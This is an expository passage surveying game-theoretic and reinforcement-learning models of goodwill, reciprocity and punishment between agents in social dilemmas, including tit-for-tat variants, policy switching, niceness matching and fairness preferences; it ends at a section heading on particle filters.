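With α and β both at 0.5, the agent must be at least 87.5% sure that its partner will cooperate before it cooperates itself. This threshold drops to 67% without envy (α = 0) and rises to almost 98% with α = 4. The agent would defect on a known defector even without envy, and envy makes cooperation with a stranger much harder to start.

Such an agent uses its partner's past moves only to predict the next one. If a partner has defected 99 times but is certain to cooperate in the next round, the agent cooperates. Any reciprocity over time must come from the rule that predicts the next move from past ones, and the inequity-averse formula doesn't include such a rule.

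The two-player result also doesn't fully extend to groups. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a guilty agent defects on any partner it expects to defect, but Hughes and colleagues found their guilty agents easy to exploit in Cleanup. One likely reason is that cleaning helps everybody. An agent that earns more than a fellow cleaner can reduce its guilt by cleaning, but the free-riders in the orchard also eat the extra apples this produces.

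### What goodwill costs in larger games

Goodwill can seem to lower a player's own payoff a lot in the Prisoner's Dilemma because the game has only two moves. Damer and Gini measured how much payoff players lose through goodwill in 1,000 of their random 16-move games, with payoffs between 0 and 1 and attitudes from −1 to 1. Each player knew the other's attitude. They found a Nash equilibrium of each game with payoffs adjusted for these attitudes, then recorded the players' payoffs when they played that equilibrium in the original game.

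An agent's payoff depended mostly on its partner's attitude. An agent with a hostile partner did badly whatever its own attitude, though it generally did better with an attitude close to 0. In *Cooperation in Games* (Damer, 2019), two indifferent players averaged 0.80 each, two players with attitudes of 0.2 averaged 0.87, and two with attitudes of 1 averaged 0.90. Raising both attitudes from 0 to 0.2 therefore produced about 70% of the gain from raising them to 1.

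Against a friendly partner, an agent with mild goodwill (an attitude of 0.1) also earned slightly more than an indifferent one, and its payoff fell only a little as its attitude rose further. Damer explains that the partner can then aim for an outcome that suits both players, because it does not have to guard against the agent switching to a move that is slightly better for the agent but much worse for the partner.

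The number of moves matters because an agent with more moves gives up less, on average, by not taking its best one. The best of 16 random payoffs between 0 and 1 averages 0.94 and the second best 0.88, so an agent can often help its partner by giving up about 0.06. With two moves, the averages are 0.67 and 0.33. Accordingly, Damer and Gini found that indifference was slightly better for the agent in two-move games, while in 16-move games a slightly positive attitude raised the agent's own payoff whenever the partner's attitude was 0 or more.

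These are averages over many games, and single games varied a good deal. The result depended on the payoffs having an upper limit. When Damer and Gini drew the payoffs from a bell curve instead, mutual goodwill still raised both players' payoffs, but each player had more to gain by caring less than its partner. With no upper limit, a few outcomes can be far better for one player than anything else in the game.

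The agents also had to know each other's attitudes. When each assumed that the other was indifferent, cooperation broke down. When each assumed that the other shared its own attitude, both did slightly worse than if they had both held the lower of the two attitudes. Small errors in estimating the partner's attitude preserved most of the benefit, but large errors did not. Even with correct estimates, the agents had to agree on an equilibrium, since a typical 16-move game had about eight. Choosing among them at random made cooperation impossible.

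Asking the partner for its attitude doesn't help. Damer found that an indifferent agent gains most by claiming an attitude of 1, the highest value tested, and that believing the claim almost always lowers the other player's payoff. The exception is when the other player is hostile, because the indifferent agent may claim to be hostile too, and a hostile player that believes this stops sacrificing its own payoff to harm its partner.

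### Whether goodwill survives selection

A designer can give an agent any attitude, but if people copy the agents that earn most, attitudes that lower an agent's earnings will disappear. Biologists and economists have studied this kind of selection in models where preferences are inherited and material payoffs determine who reproduces.

Salahshour and Couzin simulated 10,000 players who all started out selfish. In each generation, the players met in random pairs for a single round. Each knew the other's weight δ, and the pair played an equilibrium of the game defined by their weighted payoffs. Players with higher material payoffs had more offspring. Most offspring inherited their parent's weight, but about one in a thousand got a random new one.

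With T at 5, P at 1 and S at 0, conditional cooperation is possible only when R is above 4. Cooperation evolved above that value, although selfish players would still have defected, and defectors took over below it. Goodwill benefited players because others could see it. A conditional cooperator cooperates with a known altruist and defects against a known egoist, so players with higher weights received more cooperation.

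However, no type stayed dominant. Two conditional cooperators each want to match the other's move, and in the model they randomise. At R = 4.5 and a weight a of about 0.18, each cooperates half the time, for an average payoff of about 2.6. Unconditional cooperators get 4.5 from one another and from conditional cooperators, so they spread. Defectors then multiply by exploiting the unconditional cooperators, until conditional cooperators recover because they don't cooperate with defectors, and the cycle starts again.

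In the Snowdrift game, where mutual defection is the worst outcome, selection converged on players with just enough goodwill to always cooperate. Players with less goodwill lost payoff in confrontations, and selfish players could exploit those with more.

These results all assume that players know each other's true weights. A player who looked altruistic and then defected would earn 5 from each player it fooled, but the model excludes such players. Salahshour and Couzin call the assumption crucial and suggest that reputation or visible cues could make it reasonable in small groups. Damer's results on lying cast doubt on whether agents' own statements could also make it reasonable.

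In 2009 Akçay, Van Cleve and colleagues published a model in which players respond to each other's actions, in *A theory for the evolution of other-regard integrating proximate and ultimate perspectives*. Akçay, in *Evolution of motivations and behavioral responses*, illustrates it with two capuchin monkeys that can give each other food. In one example, a monkey's payoff is the square root of what it receives minus the square of what it gives. A selfish monkey gives nothing. Other monkeys try to maximise

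own payoff × (partner's payoff)^β

where β measures their regard for the partner. The monkeys keep adjusting their gifts until neither wants to change, and selection acts on the payoffs they have at that point.

The evolutionarily stable β is about 0.32. At that value, each monkey's payoff is about 84% of what the best equal exchange would give. A less caring mutant would give less, but its partner would respond to any small cut by reducing its own gifts about a third as much, and the mutant would lose more than it saved.

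This result depends on the form of the preference. If the monkeys added a weighted share of the partner's payoff to their own, the best size of gift would not depend on what they received. A monkey that gave less would then lose nothing, and selection would drive its regard for others to zero. Akçay also finds that the stable level of regard rises when the two monkeys' contributions are worth more together, as when two animals mob a predator. The monkeys don't need to know each other's preferences, but they need time to respond to each other's actions before the payoffs count, which a single simultaneous move would not allow.

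An agent with a reciprocal preference weights a co-player's payoff by how altruistic that co-player seems. Earlier work had shown that a wide variety of such preferences can survive selection, and in *Competition among cooperators*, Danielson (2002) simulated competition between them. Reciprocity was necessary for the best level of cooperation but did not guarantee it. In some runs the agents raced for the "moral high ground", while in others their preferences went through unstable cycles. Hierarchies also formed in which some cooperators exploited others, so protection against plain defectors evidently doesn't stop reciprocators from exploiting each other.

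The result is different when people cannot see each other's preferences. The review *Evolutionarily stable preferences* describes such a model, by Alger and colleagues, in which people live in groups with limited migration. The preference that survives combines self-interest with goodwill or spite and a Kantian concern, which judges a move by what would result if the other player made it too. Neighbours in these groups tend to have inherited the same preference, so the assumption that the other player will make the same move is often correct.

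But a Kantian concern gives no protection against a known defector. Suppose an agent puts weight κ on this concern and the rest on its own payoff, with no goodwill or spite. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it cooperates with a defector when κ is above 1/3, but with a cooperator only when κ is at least 1/2. So, like an agent with the linear attitude, it never cooperates conditionally in this game. A Kantian concern can survive selection because altruists mostly meet other altruists, but a designer can't count on that when agents from different developers meet.

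Selection may also favour a general preference because it is simple. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* penalises agents for complicated strategies. In a single game, the penalty favours agents that always make the same move. Across many games, having a separate rule for each adds too much complexity, and maximising an other-regarding utility can be stable again. The same simplicity makes an attitude practical in Damer and Gini's ever-changing games.

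Agents can also infer attitudes from behaviour. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2025) presents one such agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, which defeats agents with fixed attitudes. A later section describes it.

### Limiting the loss without changing the attitude

An agent can keep its attitude and limit how much it risks on its partner. Damer and Gini (2017), in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, developed a method called Restricted Stackelberg Response with Safety for agents that have a forecast of a partner's play but don't fully trust it. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower picks the best reply. The agent chooses its moves as if it were such a leader, to maximise

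w × (payoff if the forecast is right) + (1 − w) × (payoff if the partner best-responds)

subject to the condition that its expected payoff against every possible move is at least V − r. Here w is the agent's confidence in the forecast, V is the most it can guarantee itself, and r is the amount it is willing to risk. The agent sets w by comparing how well the forecast and the best-response assumption explain the partner's past moves.

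Damer and Gini give an example using a five-move version of Rock-Paper-Scissors in which some pairs of moves reward or penalise both players. The agent can guarantee itself 0 and expects its partner to play Rock. If w is below 0.6, the agent mixes two moves, for an expected payoff of 0.7 whether the partner plays Rock or best-responds. Above 0.6, it plays only the best response to Rock, which yields 1.5 if the forecast is right and −0.5 if the partner best-responds. A partner trying to harm the agent could reduce this to −1.5. The example sets r at 1.5, which allows this strategy, but an r of 0.5 would not.

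The tests of the method ran for 100 rounds with deliberately crude forecasts. The agent fell back to its guaranteed payoff against an opponent that always chose the most harmful move. When the opponent best-responded, the agent took 10 to 20 rounds to recognise this, and then outperformed the methods without a Stackelberg leader. In the Traveller's Dilemma, for instance, two players each name a number from 1 to 10. Both receive the lower number, but the lower bidder gains a bonus of 1 and the higher bidder loses 1. With the other methods, play moved towards both players saying 1. But an opponent that best-responds to a player committed to 10 will say 9 or 10, so the committed player gets at least 8.

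The method maximises the agent's own payoff, so the agent would always defect in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A designer who wanted a generous agent could instead maximise its attitude-weighted utility and keep the limit on material losses. If this agent cooperates with probability q, its expected payoff against a defector is 1 − q, which is q below the floor of 1. It can therefore cooperate with probability at most r, the risk allowance.

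Damer and Gini update the allowance after each round with a rule from an earlier method, Safe Policy Selection:

r in round n = previous r + 1/n + (expected payoff last round − V)

Suppose an agent that would otherwise always cooperate meets a constant defector and has an allowance of 1 in the first round. It cooperates for certain in round one, with probability 1/2 in round two, 1/3 in round three and so on. Over 100 rounds it loses about 5 points relative to the floor, compared with 100 without the limit. The total loss keeps growing, but the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The limit makes the agent treat a persistent defector differently from a cooperator without changing its attitude.

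This protection doesn't work in some games. If the partner has a move that hurts the agent equally whatever the agent does, every strategy has the same worst case, so the limit doesn't rule out any of them. The allowance can also grow too large. In Damer and Gini's tests, one opponent watched for 50 rounds and then began to exploit what it had learned. By then the agent had a very large allowance, and it changed its play only when its forecasts reflected the opponent's new behaviour.

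The generous agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma would be slower still, because it cooperates whatever it expects its partner to do. Each round of mutual cooperation gives it a payoff 2 above the floor, and this surplus is added to its allowance. After 50 such rounds, a partner could defect for about 100 rounds before the limit made the agent cooperate less. The agent's average payoff over all 150 rounds would then be 1, the minimum that the rule guarantees.

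## Building reciprocity as a strategy

In the last example, an agent with a loss limit went on cooperating with a defector for about a hundred rounds. A designer who wants a quicker response can build it into the agent's strategy without changing its preferences. The best-known such strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, tit-for-tat scores only 1 point less against a constant defector than it could have guaranteed by always defecting, however long the game.

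Tit-for-tat won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980, even though entrants to the second knew the results of the first. But *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007) points out that no player in those tournaments ever made a wrong move by accident.

### How one mistake echoes

The table shows the moves of two pairs of players, with the first player's move on the left. In each pair, the first player defects by mistake in round 2.

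| Round | Two tit-for-tat players | Two win-stay, lose-shift players |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | C, C |
| 2 | D, C (mistake) | D, C (mistake) |
| 3 | C, D | D, D |
| 4 | D, C | C, C |
| 5 | C, D | C, C |

The tit-for-tat players take turns defecting, each to punish the other's last defection, which lowers their average payoff from 3 to 2.5. Only another mistake can end the cycle, and it is as likely to lead to constant defection as to cooperation. However rare the mistakes are, in the long run the pair spends equal time in all four outcomes and averages 2.25, the same as two players who choose by tossing coins.

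One repair is to forgive some defections at random. Generous tit-for-tat always returns cooperation, and after a defection it still cooperates with probability q. The echo stops as soon as either player forgives, so with q at 1/3 a mistake leads to two retaliations on average. With these payoffs, 1/3 is also the highest value of q that gives a partner no reason to defect. A partner that defects once gains 2. When it cooperates in the next round, the generous player cooperates only with probability q, so the partner loses 3 × (1 − q) on average, which is 2 when q is 1/3. However, a constant defector still gets cooperation in a third of rounds. It averages 2.33 per round while the generous player averages 0.67, so the generous player's shortfall from the floor keeps growing.

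Grim (1996), in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, reran a simulation by Nowak and Sigmund in which 121 slightly error-prone strategies spread or shrank according to their payoffs. Defectors led at first, but tit-for-tat had displaced them by the 250th generation. It then gave way to versions that forgave 10%, 20% and finally 30% of defections. When Grim put the players on a grid, where each copied its most successful neighbour, a forgiveness rate of 2/3 did best. A constant defector would earn 3.67 a round against such a player, more than two cooperators each earn from each other, so this much generosity probably works only where generous players mostly have each other as neighbours.

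Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after a payoff of 1 or 0. In round 3 of the table, the player who defected by mistake defects again because its last move won, while the victim shifts to defection. Both then get 1, so both shift back to cooperation. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, credit the rule's success in their simulations partly to this repair and partly to its exploitation of unconditional cooperators. If it defects by accident against an unconditional cooperator, it gets 5 and keeps defecting. This exploitation helps the rule survive selection but would make it a poor partner.

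Win-stay, lose-shift is also a weak deterrent at these payoffs. The player who defected gets 5 and then 1, the same total as two rounds of cooperation. A constant defector alternates between 5 and 1, averaging 3, while its win-stay, lose-shift partner averages 0.5. The strategy deters defection better when the benefit of cooperation is larger relative to its cost. Imhof and colleagues modelled selection among unconditional cooperators, defectors, tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift in a game where cooperating costs c and gives the partner b. In large populations, win-stay, lose-shift took over when b was more than twice c, and defectors took over otherwise. Tit-for-tat never took over, but when it was left out, b had to be at least three times c for win-stay, lose-shift to do so.

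The repair also depends on players moving simultaneously. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* shows that when players take turns and may make mistakes, every stable cooperative strategy with a one-round memory has to forgive at random.

### Reciprocity by degrees

Help often comes in amounts, and an agent can return part of what it received. Polevoy, de Weerdt and Jonker (2018), in *Towards Decision Support in Reciprocation*, represent each action by a number, positive if it helps the recipient and negative if it harms. Every agent has an innate kindness k, which is also its first action, and a reciprocation coefficient r between 0 and 1. A "fixed" agent mixes its partner's last action with its own kindness:

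next action = (1 − r) × k + r × partner's last action

A "floating" agent uses its own last action in place of its kindness:

next action = (1 − r) × own last action + r × partner's last action

Suppose agent A has a kindness of 0, agent B has a kindness of 0.5, and both have r = 0.5. The table gives A's action and then B's.

| Step | Both fixed | Both floating | A fixed, B floating |
|---|---|---|---|
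| 0 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.125, 0.375 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.125, 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.188, 0.313 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.125, 0.188 |
| Limit | 0.167, 0.333 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

The proof for two fixed agents is short. An agent's kindness doesn't change, so its action changes only when its partner's does, and by r times as much. The partner's change is in turn a response to the agent's own earlier change. Each change is therefore r₁ × r₂ times the one two steps before, which is a quarter here, and the swings die out as long as the two coefficients are not both 1. At the limit neither action changes, which gives two equations with the solution

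A's limit = [(1 − r₁)k₁ + r₁(1 − r₂)k₂] / (1 − r₁r₂)

The excluded case, where both coefficients are 1, is tit-for-tat. If one agent starts at 1 and the other at 0, they swap actions forever.

So partial reciprocation stops the echo for both types, but only fixed agents recover completely from a mistake, because their limit depends solely on kindness and the coefficients. If two floating agents have settled at 0.25 and one gives 0.05 by mistake, both give 0.15 from then on.

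Floating agents cope better with defectors. Facing a partner that always gives 0, a floating agent with B's settings gives 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, for a total of 1. A fixed agent with the same settings never gives less than 0.25 a round. The danger of floating, shown in the last column of the table, is that a fixed partner's kindness determines the level at which giving settles. Polevoy and colleagues proved a similar result for networks in which every agent also responds to its neighbours as a group. If at least one agent is fixed, the kindness of the floating agents has no effect on where the network settles.

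The model contains no payoffs, so it predicts where an exchange will settle but not whether reciprocating is worthwhile. Its coefficients also stay the same whatever a partner does, and Polevoy and colleagues did not test it on data.

### Switching between two trained policies

Coins has no labelled move to copy and no number attached to each action. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) build the equivalent of tit-for-tat from two policies and a running total of the partner's gains.

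1. Two copies of a learner train together on the sum of both players' rewards, which gives a cooperative policy. Two more train on their own rewards, which gives a selfish one.
2. The agent starts a game with the cooperative policy. After each action by its partner, it simulates the future twice, once from the partner's actual action and once from what the cooperative policy would have done. Both simulations continue with cooperative play.
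3. The difference in the partner's total reward is its gain from deviating. The agent adds this to a running debit.
4. If the debit passes a threshold, the agent plays the selfish policy for k steps. It chooses k so that the punishment costs the partner more than α times the debit.
5. The agent then clears the debit and goes back to the cooperative policy.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner that defects against a cooperator gains 2, then loses 2 in each round of mutual defection that follows. With the threshold at 1 and α at 1.5, the punishment has to reduce the partner's payoff by more than 3, so it lasts two rounds and leaves the partner 2 worse off overall. Lerer and Peysakhovich proved that, under suitable conditions on the two policies and with enough weight on the future, a self-interested partner does best by cooperating.

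Simulated futures are noisy, so the agent sometimes records a gain where there was none. A higher threshold prevents false alarms but lets a partner take more before the agent responds. A higher α deters more strongly but makes each false alarm more harmful.

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the method in Coins and in a version of the video game Pong where a player who scores gains 1 and the other player loses 2. They measured how well a strategy did with a copy of itself, how well it did against a selfish partner compared with how a selfish agent did, and whether its partner gained by cooperating. The switching agent did well on all three. Grim trigger, which never returns to cooperation, did badly even with its own copy because it eventually mistook cooperation for defection. A selfish learner trained against the switching agent learned to cooperate.

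Unlike tit-for-tat, the agent resumes cooperation after k steps even if its partner defected throughout. In the example above, a constant defector therefore exploits the agent in one round out of every three. The defector averages 2.33 and the agent 0.67, as with generous tit-for-tat, so the agent's loss again keeps growing.

The same researchers proposed a simpler trigger in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (2017). The agent looks only at its own past rewards and defects when they fall too low, so it can respond to a partner whose actions it can't see. Over a short stretch, however, it can't tell a selfish partner from bad luck.

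### Matching a co-player's niceness

Eccles and colleagues doubted that two policies were enough for games such as Cleanup. Cooperation there comes in degrees and may involve a division of labour, so there may be no single cooperative policy to learn. They instead proposed an agent called an imitator, which learns to be as nice as its co-player.

The imitator trains a network to predict its own future reward from the co-player's situation and action. An action's niceness is the difference it makes to that prediction:

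niceness = Q(situation, action) − V(situation)

Here V is the reward the imitator expects before it knows which action the co-player takes. The imitator adds up niceness over time, with older actions counting for less:

N now = γ × previous N + niceness of the latest action

It applies the same network to its own actions to estimate how nice it has been to the co-player. Its reward is then the material payoff plus a scaled penalty for any mismatch:

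−(own N − co-player's N)²

Suppose neither player in Coins has stolen anything, and then the co-player steals a coin, an act with a niceness of −0.35. The gap in niceness between the players is now 0.35. The imitator can close it by stealing a coin too, or wait for it to fade. With γ at 0.9, about a third of the gap would remain after ten steps. The imitator is penalised equally for being too nice and too nasty, so it prefers to match the co-player's niceness, whatever the level.

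The trained network assigned an average value of −0.35 to taking the wrong coin. The value for picking up one's own coin, or none, was almost exactly zero. A theft reduces the victim's reward by 2, but the network also assigned negative values to steps towards the victim's coins, so its prediction probably already included much of the loss before the coin was taken.

Eccles and colleagues trained one selfish learner alongside imitators, with four imitators in the five-player games. In Cleanup, the selfish learner began leading cleaning trips that the imitators joined. In Harvest, if agents pick apples steadily, the average picking time is halfway through the episode. Selfish groups stripped the orchard so early that their average was a tenth of the way through. Groups with imitators went through a similar collapse early in training and then recovered.

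The selfish learner cooperated only while the imitators were there. When Eccles and colleagues put several copies of it together in Cleanup and let them keep learning, their cleaning and rewards quickly fell. However, the imitators that used the network responded fairly weakly to the selfish learner. On a measure of how strongly one agent's behaviour influences another's, the selfish learner scored 0.35 with these imitators, compared with 0.27 between ordinary selfish agents and 0.97 with imitators that used a hand-written count of cleaning actions.

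In Coins, both kinds of imitator did better than selfish pairs but fell short of the near-perfect cooperation that policy switching achieves. Eccles and colleagues think a sharp switch between two policies is easier for a learner to understand than a gradual adjustment.

### Reciprocal Q-Augmentation

Morri and colleagues combine a sharp switch with an agent that learns from its own reward alone. Their method starts with a three-part model of the co-player. An encoder updates a summary of play after every step, using the situation and both agents' actions. An inference function turns the summary into a short list of numbers, z, that describes how the co-player is currently behaving. A conjecture function then predicts the co-player's reply from the situation, z and an action the agent is considering.

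The three parts train together on stretches of past play. Training penalises wrong predictions. It also penalises sudden jumps in z, so that one odd move doesn't overturn the whole description. In the repeated games the agents move simultaneously, so the co-player can't respond to the current action, and the conjecture can only capture correlations between the two agents' moves.

The agent uses the prediction to put itself in the co-player's place. It already has a Q-function, Q(s, own action, other's action), for its own future reward. Swapping the two actions gives an estimate of the co-player's future reward, and the agent adds or subtracts that estimate:

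cooperative Q = Q(s, own, other) + α × Q(s, predicted reply, own)

defective Q = Q(s, own, other) − α × Q(s, predicted reply, own)

The two versions may use different values of α. The table shows both versions calculated for one round of Morri and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. In this example, α is 1 and the prediction is correct.

| Agent's move, co-player's move | Own payoff | Payoff with roles swapped | Cooperative Q | Defective Q |
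|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| D, C | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| C, D | 0 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| D, D | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The cooperative Q is a linear attitude with an estimate in place of the co-player's actual payoff. Like other linear attitudes, it can make the agent cooperate with defectors too, and in a single round of this game it does so for any α above 1/3. When the agent played only the cooperative policy against PPO, it earned 2.9 to PPO's 3.8 in a Stag Hunt, and 4.9 to PPO's 8.5 in a Traveller's Dilemma with bids from 2 to 10.

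The agent therefore trains a policy on each Q-function and switches between them. It begins with the cooperative policy and after each step calculates a shortfall δ, which is the cooperative Q it would expect if the co-player followed the agent's own cooperative policy, minus the cooperative Q given what the co-player actually did. It keeps a running sum that cannot go below zero, a test that statisticians call CUSUM:

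G = max(0, previous G + δ)

When G passes a threshold, the agent resets G to zero and plays the defective policy for K steps without scoring the co-player. It then returns to the cooperative policy.

Suppose the threshold is 5 and the cooperative policy cooperates 95% of the time. Ignoring future rounds, the agent expects a payoff of 2.85 when it cooperates. If the co-player defects, the agent gets 0 and G rises by 2.85. A second defection in the next round takes G to 5.7 and triggers the switch. If the co-player cooperates, the agent gets 3 and G falls by 0.15, so it takes 19 rounds of cooperation to cancel one defection. If the cooperative policy never defected, cooperation would not reduce G, and an isolated defection would keep counting towards the threshold until the next punishment.

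The role-swapped term doesn't depend on what the co-player did, so it cancels out of δ. The test therefore measures the harm to the agent, whereas Lerer and Peysakhovich's debit measures the co-player's gain. A co-player that hurt itself to hurt the agent would raise G but add nothing to the debit.

Morri and colleagues ran the switching agent against PPO in two ways. In one, they trained the switching agent's two policies beforehand and froze them. In the other, the agent learned both while playing against PPO. The table gives the joint payoffs at the end of training.

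| Game | Best possible | PPO with its copy | PPO with frozen switcher | PPO with learning switcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveller's Dilemma | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

The Prisoner's Dilemma result is the most impressive, because the learning switcher started with no advantage and observed only its own reward. In the Traveller's Dilemma, its gain over PPO's self-play is no larger than the variation between runs.

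The fourth game was CleanUp-Lite, a two-player version of Cleanup in which an agent can zap the other to put it out of action for five rounds. PPO reached a joint reward of 14 when paired with a copy of itself, 16 with the switching agent, and 18 with an agent that always used the cooperative policy, although the ranges overlapped over five runs. The switching agent got PPO to clean more, but it attempted about 60,000 zaps during training, compared with 31,000 for the cooperative agent. A zapped agent can't clean, so zapping also harms the punisher. The test may also be a poor fit for this game, because it judges the co-player by what the agent itself would do, when the best arrangement may be for the two to do different jobs.

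The method works only for two players. Morri and colleagues chose this setting because an agent then knows who defected and can punish that player without affecting anyone else. The players also need the same actions and the same kind of game, though their payoffs can differ in size. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player's payoffs were 9, 7, −2 and −4, two agents with the cooperative policy still reached the best joint result. The method is slightly less independent than it sounds, because the formula for updating the policies averages over the co-player's actual policy, which the agent is not supposed to know.

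### Information, false alarms and forgiveness

| | Policy switching | Niceness matching | Reciprocal Q-Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training before play | Both policies | None | Optional |
| Rewards needed | Both players' | Own | Own |
| Other needs | A simulator of the game | Co-player's situation and actions, symmetric game | Co-player's actions, full view of the game, similar roles |
| Likely false alarms | Noisy simulations | Misjudging actions the co-player rarely takes | Errors in learned Q-values |
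| Return to cooperation | After a punishment sized to the offence | Gradually, at a speed set by γ | After K steps |

The three methods differ most clearly in their access to rewards. Policy switching suits a designer who can simulate the whole game and train both sides in advance. The other two methods use the agent's own experience in place of the partner's reward, so they need the two players to be alike. None of the three estimates how much the partner cares about the agent's payoff or predicts how the agent's actions will change what the partner learns.

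The network can misjudge actions that the co-player would hardly ever take, because it has little experience of them. Eccles and colleagues reduce these misjudgements by penalising the imitator for taking such actions. Without this penalty, results in Cleanup varied more between runs. Imitators trained with the penalty but no reward for matching niceness did no better than selfish agents.

False alarms are most dangerous when both agents punish. Suppose two agents use Morri and colleagues' switching rule, with K = 2 and a threshold so low that one defection trips it. If the first defects by mistake for two rounds, the second begins its own two-round punishment one round later. The second is then still defecting when the first returns to cooperation, which sets off another punishment. The pair never gets back to mutual cooperation, and each agent averages 1.67 instead of 3. This is a slower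 version of the tit-for-tat echo, and it stops if the threshold is too high for a single punishment to trip. Morri and colleagues' self-play results come from the cooperative policy alone, so they don't show whether two switching agents would recover.

A fixed punishment length also lets a constant defector exploit the agent each time the agent returns to cooperation. With K = 2 and a threshold that one defection trips, this happens in 34 of the first 100 rounds. Doubling the punishment after each relapse would cut this to six rounds, but each later false alarm between two cooperators would also trigger a punishment twice as long as the one before.

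## Inferring how much a partner cares about one's payoff

Tit-for-tat and the switching agents need to recognise a defection. They can't do that in Damer and Gini's games, which keep changing and whose moves aren't labelled as cooperation or defection. An agent also can't predict its partner by counting past moves, because it has never seen the partner play the current game. The partner's attitude does carry over from one game to the next, but the partner may lie about it, so the agent has to infer it from the partner's choices.

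Suppose the partner can take 0.80 and leave the agent 0.30, or take 0.70 and leave the agent 0.90. A partner that picks the second option gives up 0.10 to give the agent 0.60 more, so its attitude is at least 1/6. If it declines in the next game to give up 0.30 to raise the agent's payoff by 0.50, its attitude is at most 0.6. Repeating a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 would reveal much less. A partner that expects cooperation defects in that game at every attitude below 2/3, so, as Damer and Gini point out, a hostile partner looks the same as one with an attitude of 0.5.

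### Goodwill that depends on the partner

An agent that has estimated its partner's attitude still needs a rule for responding to it. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, proposed that people feel more goodwill towards those who have more goodwill themselves. Player i's weight on player j's payoff is

weight = (aᵢ + λaⱼ) / (1 + λ)

aᵢ is i's altruism and aⱼ is j's, both between −1 and 1, and λ is between 0 and 1. When λ = 0, the formula is the fixed linear attitude. Players don't know each other's altruism, so they judge it from behaviour, and any move a player makes can change how others treat them.

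Levine tested the formula on ultimatum games, in which one player demands a share of $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. About half the players demanded roughly $6, which 80% of the others would accept. Demands of around $7 had a 65% chance of acceptance. With λ = 0, these figures require Levine's typical player to be indifferent between accepting and refusing a $7 demand. Accepting is worth 3 + 7a, so a = −3/7. But a player this hostile would do better to demand $7, with an expected value of 3.71, than $6, with an expected value of 3.43. Fixed attitudes therefore can't explain both the refusals and the modest demands. With λ above zero, a large demand is a sign of spite, so even a fairly mild player may refuse it.

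A range of λ values fitted the data, and Levine used λ = 0.45 and three types of player. The table gives the weight a player of each type puts on the payoff of a partner whose type they know.

| Player | Altruistic partner (a = 0.29) | Normal partner (a = −0.22) | Spiteful partner (a = −0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic, 28% of people | 0.29 | 0.13 | −0.08 |
| Normal, 52% | −0.06 | −0.22 | −0.43 |
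| Spiteful, 20% | −0.53 | −0.69 | −0.90 |

Levine then applied these values to a different experiment, in which two players take turns choosing whether to grab 80% of a pot or pass and double it. The altruists' 0.29 came from the last move of this game, but the earlier moves did test the values. On average, players' choices fell 1.5 cents short of the best choice under Levine's preferences, and 14.5 cents short of the best choice for a selfish player. Still, the table implies that 72% of people would pay something to make even an altruist worse off, which is hard to believe.

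The formula also adjusts the weight too little to protect a generous agent. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent needs a weight of at least 2/3 to cooperate with a cooperator, so an agent that cooperates with its own type must have an altruism of at least 2/3. If it learns that its partner is selfish, with an altruism of 0, its weight falls by at most half, to no less than 1/3. That is still above 1/4, the weight below which it would defect against a defector, so it keeps cooperating with a partner it knows to be selfish.

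In Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, goodwill depends on what the partner intends to do in the current game, whatever sort of person the partner is. A player's kindness is

kindness = (payoff given − equitable payoff) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

The equitable payoff is halfway between the most and the least that the player could give the partner, leaving out options that are worse for both. In an example from Columbia University lecture slides, a player has four options, which give the player and the partner 3 and 9, 4 and 5, 7 and 1, or −1 and −1. The last option is worse for both than any other, so the equitable payoff is halfway between 9 and 1, which is 5. By Rabin's formula, the kindness of the four options is 0.4, 0, −0.4 and −0.6.

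The player's utility is then

U = own payoff + partner's kindness × (1 + own kindness)

If the partner is being unkind, the player gains utility by being unkind in return. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs cut to a fifth (1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0), players who both expect mutual cooperation each see a kindness of 1/2 in the other, and cooperating gives a utility of 1.35 against 1.25 for defecting. When both expect mutual defection, the kindness is −1/2, and defecting gives −0.05 against −0.75 for cooperating. Rabin's players therefore cooperate conditionally, which no constant weight on the partner's payoff can produce in this game. At the original payoffs, however, defecting on a cooperator would give 5.25 and cooperating only 3.75, because kindness has a limited range and high stakes outweigh it.

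Intentions matter in this model because a player's kindness depends on what it did compared with what it could have done. If the partner can only cooperate, its kindness is zero and a Rabin player defects on it.

Levine objected that no single idea of a fair payoff suits every game, and preferred to model players who ask whether their opponents are nice people. A more practical problem for designers is that Rabin's players need to know what their partner intends and what the partner expects of them, which the theory takes from the equilibrium. Both cooperation and defection are equilibria in the scaled-down game, and the theory doesn't specify which one an agent should expect from a stranger or how the agent should revise that expectation after a round.

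### Estimating an attitude with a particle filter

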